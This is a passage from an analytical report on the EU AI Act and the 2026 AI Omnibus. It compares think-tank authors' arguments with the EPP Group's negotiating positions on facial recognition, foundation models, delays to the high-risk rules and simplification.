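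The legislators relied mainly on the EU's power over the single market. They argued that AI systems move easily across borders, that some member states were already considering their own rules, and that differing rules would divide the market. This power lets the EU set requirements for a product even if schools or hospitals use it. The Act can require a company to test its exam-marking software for accuracy, but each country still decides what its pupils learn.

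The EU's power to legislate for the single market has limits. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising because the treaty gives the Union no general power to regulate the market. Facial recognition by police has little to do with trade, so for this and two other police uses the legislators also relied on Article 16 of the treaty, which covers personal data.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This addresses part of Turk's complaint about powers, although the Act still covers ordinary policing. But it also leaves intelligence services outside the Act's limits on surveillance, and a liberal who fears "Big Brother" would most want limits on those services. Those limits have to come from national law and other sources, such as human rights treaties.

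Turk's claim that power is moving to Brussels is better supported. The Act prevents member states from restricting the development, sale or use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. Member states keep general laws with other aims, such as labour law, and may give workers stronger protection against employers' use of AI. The AI Omnibus went further by giving the AI Office sole supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems when the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The Commission also gained supervision of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

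Subsidiarity concerns whether the EU needs to use a power, which is a separate question from whether it has that power. Lilkov's warning about 27 sets of requirements is a good reason for a common law on hiring software sold across Europe, but a much weaker reason for one on a camera system that a city's police force uses only on its own streets.

The Martens Centre's blog post *Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the principle a wider meaning. It reflects on a papal encyclical, without discussing the AI Act or the EU's powers, and treats subsidiarity as keeping families, communities and local institutions able to act responsibly. It warns against concentrated market power as well as state centralisation, whereas Turk writes almost entirely about the state. The encyclical, Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), holds that technology is "never neutral", because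 the people who design, fund, govern and use it shape its character. Turk, by contrast, calls technology "values-neutral". If the Pope is right, rules on use alone may come too late, because developers have already built some of their choices into the product.

### Late AI products in Europe

Turk predicts that the Act will deprive Europeans of the best AI tools and make investors hesitate. As evidence, he says that Google's and Microsoft's tools reached Europe late or not at all, which he blames on the GDPR. Google's chatbot Bard fits this account. It opened in the EU in July 2023, about two months after its wide international release, because Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions.

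Later delays confirm that the problem is real, but most appear to stem from laws other than the AI Act. In June 2024 Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after the Irish regulator asked it to stop plans to train on Europeans' public posts, and it released a limited version in March 2025. Meta also withheld models that process images from the EU in 2024, citing data protection rules. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, and in late 2025 it delayed live translation through its earphones. Apple blamed both delays on the Digital Markets Act, which imposes competition rules on the largest platforms.

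The cause of the delay is less clear for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which reached the EU in February 2025, more than two months after its American release. Sora was also delayed in Britain, where the AI Act does not apply.

The AI Act is also unlikely to have directly caused most of these delays, because they began before its first rules applied in February 2025. Companies may have held products back in anticipation of the rules, but such decisions are hard to trace. The high-risk rules, which are the main concern of Turk's prediction, cannot yet have kept a product off the market by requiring an assessment.

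The delays that Turk cites against the AI Act also count against his own remedy, because the GDPR caused them and is the type of law he recommends. It applies to personal data whatever technology a company uses, and Meyers and colleagues list data protection among the areas where the EU has long followed technology neutrality.

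## What EPP politicians sought, and how it compares

Turk published his blog post against the AI Act exactly one month before Parliament's final vote on 13 March 2024. But 153 EPP Group members voted for the Act, one voted against, four abstained and 20 did not vote, according to European Union roll-call records. The Group had wanted a binding law throughout the negotiations, though one with fewer burdens for small firms and more freedom for the police.

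### The negotiators and their aims

Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees led its work on the Act. Their rapporteurs, who lead the drafting and negotiate for the whole Parliament, were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The EPP Group had to work through shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for their own group. These were Deirdre Clune of Ireland in the internal market committee and Axel Voss of Germany in the civil liberties committee.

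Five other committees gave formal opinions, and EPP members drafted two of them. Eva Maydell of Bulgaria drafted the industry committee's opinion, and other members responded with the 255 proposed changes in the European Parliament's *Amendments 127* (2022). Voss drafted the legal affairs committee's opinion, which drew the 218 proposed changes in the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022). The numbering in these documents starts at 127 and 310, which suggests that Maydell's draft had proposed 126 changes to the Commission's text and Voss's had proposed 309.

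Voss also wrote a broader, non-binding report on AI for a special committee. Parliament approved it on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament sets out a roadmap to 2030*. In an EPP Group brochure about that committee, Maydell and Voss say they pushed for the EU to adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system, so that democracies would at least be regulating the same thing. They also wanted ambitious sandboxes, exemptions for research and open-source software, and support for smaller companies, and they insisted that standards and guidelines be ready before the Act came into force.

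The adopted Act met most of these demands. Its definition closely follows the OECD's, it contains both exemptions, and it requires member states to set up sandboxes. Maydell and Voss write that the Group's approach "greatly influenced" the Act, but that claim is hard to test because other groups and many governments wanted several of the same things. The demand about standards was not met, because the Act entered into force before the standards were finished.

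The Group's position on high-risk systems hardly changed over the years. Geoffroy Didier, its negotiator on an earlier resolution about AI ethics, said in an EPP Group statement that a leisure app on a phone should not face the same constraints as facial recognition. The Commission's draft already made that distinction, so the disagreement was about which systems should count as high-risk. In the EPP Group's *Don't fear AI, but regulate risks* (2023), Voss complained that some people had a "fear-driven approach to AI" and asked for flexible rules that would spare small firms unnecessary paperwork.

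### Facial recognition by police

The Group's sharpest conflict with the rest of Parliament was over police use of live facial recognition. The text before the two lead committees in May 2023 banned the technology in public places without exception. Voss wanted police to be able to use it to find victims such as missing children, to prevent imminent threats such as terrorist attacks, and in criminal investigations. The committees rejected the Group's amendments on 11 May, but EPP members still backed the text as a whole. The European Parliament's *Roll call vote results* (2023) lists Clune and Maydell among the 83 members in favour.

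The Group tried again in the full Parliament on 14 June with a more modest request. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reports that the new amendments would have restored the Commission's original exceptions for finding a missing person, locating a suspect in a serious crime or preventing a terrorist attack. Parliament rejected all the amendments. The European Conservative's *Biometric surveillance ban upheld as EU Parliament adopts AI Act* calls this a last-minute push. Benifei saw it as an attempt to reopen an agreement between the groups and said it had "totally failed". Parliament then adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and Benifei said a very large majority of the EPP Group had supported it.

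Six months later, the negotiations with member states brought back exceptions much like those the Group had asked for. The Commission had proposed such exceptions in 2021 and national governments wanted to keep them, so the Group's request may not have been the cause.

### The dispute over foundation models

The Group took a stricter line on general-purpose models, which negotiators then called foundation models. Clune said in May 2023 that the Group had wanted clear rules for these models from the start, and that Parliament's text included the Group's proposal. The rules would also require companies to share information along the supply chain, so that a firm building on another company's model could learn enough to comply.

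In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy put these rules in doubt. In a joint paper, the three governments proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct and publish documentation about their models, with no fines at first. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology. France and Germany also had companies to protect, since Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were building foundation models.

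The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2023) also supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency standards. Citing the Commission's own data, it said that the Act could cost a company with 50 employees well over €300,000 for a single AI product. That is at least ten times the upper figure that Lilkov took from a study for the Commission. The larger sum probably includes setting up a complete quality management system, which a company would not have to build again for each product.

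The three governments all had leaders from outside the EPP, and the EPP Group did not adopt their position. After the deal of December 2023, Clune said in the Group's press release *New EU rules for Artificial intelligence allow for innovation and regulate risks* (2023) that regulating foundation models was "not inherently anti-innovation" and could attract investment by making AI more trustworthy. In the same release, Voss stressed that the Group had argued against over-regulation. The final text combined the two approaches by setting binding duties for general-purpose models, heavier for those with systemic risk, while letting providers follow a code of practice to show that they comply.

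### From the Act to the AI Omnibus

Voss helped negotiate the Act but was not satisfied with it. In *The AI Act is an important step forward with many question marks*, an interview with the Greek newspaper To Vima after the vote, he called the Act more flexible and future-proof than many earlier digital laws. But he also found its wording vague and its governance over-complicated, which he blamed on the rush to finish before the European elections. He thought the EU had covered most of AI's risks but done too little to promote its opportunities.

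In December 2023 Voss said the task was to make the agreed rules work in practice, but by 2026 the Group wanted to change them. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025 under Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology. Virkkunen is a Finnish EPP politician who had been a substitute member of the special committee on AI. This time the Group also had one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, Arba Kokalari of Sweden. The other was Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. Voss again negotiated for the Group in the civil liberties committee.

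Before the committee vote of 18 March, the EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026) called for companies to get more time and for products already covered by a safety law for their industry not to face a second set of rules. Kokalari argued that strict or unclear rules might discourage companies from adding useful and safe AI features. The Group also supported a ban on tools that make fake nude images of real people without their consent, provided that the ban did not block legitimate photo editing, healthcare or fashion applications.

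Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to a European Union press release. In the final vote on 16 June, 423 members voted for the agreed text, 57 voted against and 174 abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. In the EPP Group, 167 members voted in favour, none voted against and one abstained. Most Social Democrats, liberals and Greens also voted in favour. Three groups to the right of the EPP accounted for 135 of the abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that these three groups and the liberals who voted for the text all thought it did not simplify enough.

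The Council gave the AI Omnibus its final approval on 29 June, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once it confirmed that standards and other aids were available, and no later than the new dates below. The legislators fixed the dates instead, so the rules will apply then even if the standards are late again.

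| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of these models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in the listed fields | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one sandbox available to each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
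| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |

Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models could therefore begin on schedule in August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Under the text published by the European Union, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control also no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that sends lifts to the busiest floors would normally be exempt from the high-risk rules on this ground, but software that controls the brakes would not. This change addresses Kokalari's complaint about safe features quite directly.

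The Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The maker of a factory robot will follow the machinery law, and the Commission can add health and safety requirements for AI to that law. Medical devices, toys and lifts stay under the Act. The Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it will limit for these products because their own laws already give equal or better protection. Manufacturers got less than the full transfer to sectoral law that DIGITALEUROPE had sought.

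Small firms can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and so can "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized firm but are not yet large. The lower cap on fines for small firms now covers small mid-caps. The duty to train staff is weaker for all companies, which must support AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

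### Whether the delay weakens protection

Civil society groups saw the Commission's November 2025 proposals, which were presented together with changes to the GDPR, as a major rollback of digital rights. Jahangir (2025), in *What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?*, reports both this criticism and the Commission's reply that the laws needed updating to work in practice. In Parliament, the Greens and The Left argued that the Act did not need reopening and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though both groups welcomed the ban on tools for making fake nude images. Most Greens then voted for the law, while most members of The Left voted against it.

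Supporters reply that companies cannot meet requirements that nobody has yet spelled out. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives this reason for the delay, which is meant to ensure that standards and support measures are in place. Supporters can also point to protections that the Omnibus added or kept. The Commission had proposed ending providers' duty to register systems in the listed fields that they judge not to be high-risk, but the legislators kept the duty and only shortened the entry.

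The supporters' reply justifies a delay, but part of the loss is permanent. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly. If a company begins selling a hiring program in November 2027 and never changes it much, private employers can keep using it, and neither they nor the company will have to meet those rules. Under the old timetable, this was true only of programs first sold before August 2026. Equality and data protection law still apply, but the tests and records that would help a rejected applicant may never exist. The legislators could have set a later deadline for such programs, as they did for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

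### How the three authors compare with the Group

Lilkov agrees with the Group on the main choice, a single binding law with help for small firms. Voss's complaint about over-complicated governance also resembles Lilkov's worry about too many boards. But Lilkov thought even the Commission's ban on facial recognition was too narrow, whereas the Group wanted to keep the exceptions for police. Lilkov is also less confident than Clune, who said in 2023 that the Act could become the global standard.

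Punev comes closest to the Group's 2026 position. He asked for lighter duties and more sector-specific rules two years before the Group negotiated both. But he also wanted stronger individual rights and a liability law, neither of which appears among the Group's aims for the Omnibus. Voss, Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Liability Directive, was closer to Punev on liability and opposed the Commission's decision to drop the directive. Punev also wanted to limit intrusion by EU authorities, whereas the Omnibus gives the AI Office more systems to supervise.

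Turk shares Voss's dislike of fear-driven rules but agrees with him on little else. The paper by France, Germany and Italy was closer to Turk's view that law should address uses, though the three governments accepted the high-risk rules that he rejects. His fear of state surveillance also conflicts with what the Group requested for the police. The Group also supported the ban on tools for fake nude images, which is another rule aimed at AI.

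Several of the three authors' recommendations resemble provisions that the EU adopted, although some of these provisions are older than the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Author | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes that do not depend on national goodwill | Lilkov | The Act made them compulsory; the Omnibus also allows one at EU level |
| More resources for enforcement | Lilkov | The Act requires them for national authorities, the Omnibus for the AI Office |
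| Less red tape for small firms | Lilkov, Punev | The Omnibus simplified documentation and quality management |
| More rules by sector | Punev | The Omnibus moved machinery to its own law |
| Relief for open-source models | Punev | The Act already contained it when he wrote |
| A law dividing liability | Punev | The Commission dropped its proposal |
| The same rule whatever the tool | Turk | Not adopted |

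### Evidence of influence

No source found for this report shows that the Centre's texts changed the Act or the Omnibus. The Group's press releases of May 2023, December 2023 and March 2026 do not mention the Centre. Punev's first chapter appeared in April 2024, after Parliament had voted, so it cannot have shaped the original Act. Lilkov's 2021 article came early enough to influence the Act, but the ideas it shares with the final text were common among industry groups and governments.

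The Omnibus came after all three authors' main texts, so they could have influenced it. In its announcement, the Council traces the simplification programme to other sources, namely reports by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi and a declaration by EU leaders in Budapest in November 2024. Small firms and manufacturers also asked for delay and fewer overlapping rules, and they had more to gain from lobbying for these changes than the Centre did. The Centre's close personal ties to the party make informal influence plausible, but the same ties would exist if its authors were repeating ideas already popular in the party.

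The Centre itself addressed simplification mostly through invited guests. *Simplifying Digital Rules & EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), released on 22 April, features Zach Meyers, the lead author of the paper on technological neutrality. *Keys to Europe's deregulation efforts* (2026), the interview with Bradford, followed on 3 July, four days after the Council's final approval. Both came too late to affect the Commission's proposal, and only the first preceded the political agreement, by about two weeks. In the autumn the Centre published pieces on working with India to shape AI and with Canada on AI threats, which are closer to Punev's call for cooperation abroad than to the details of the Act.
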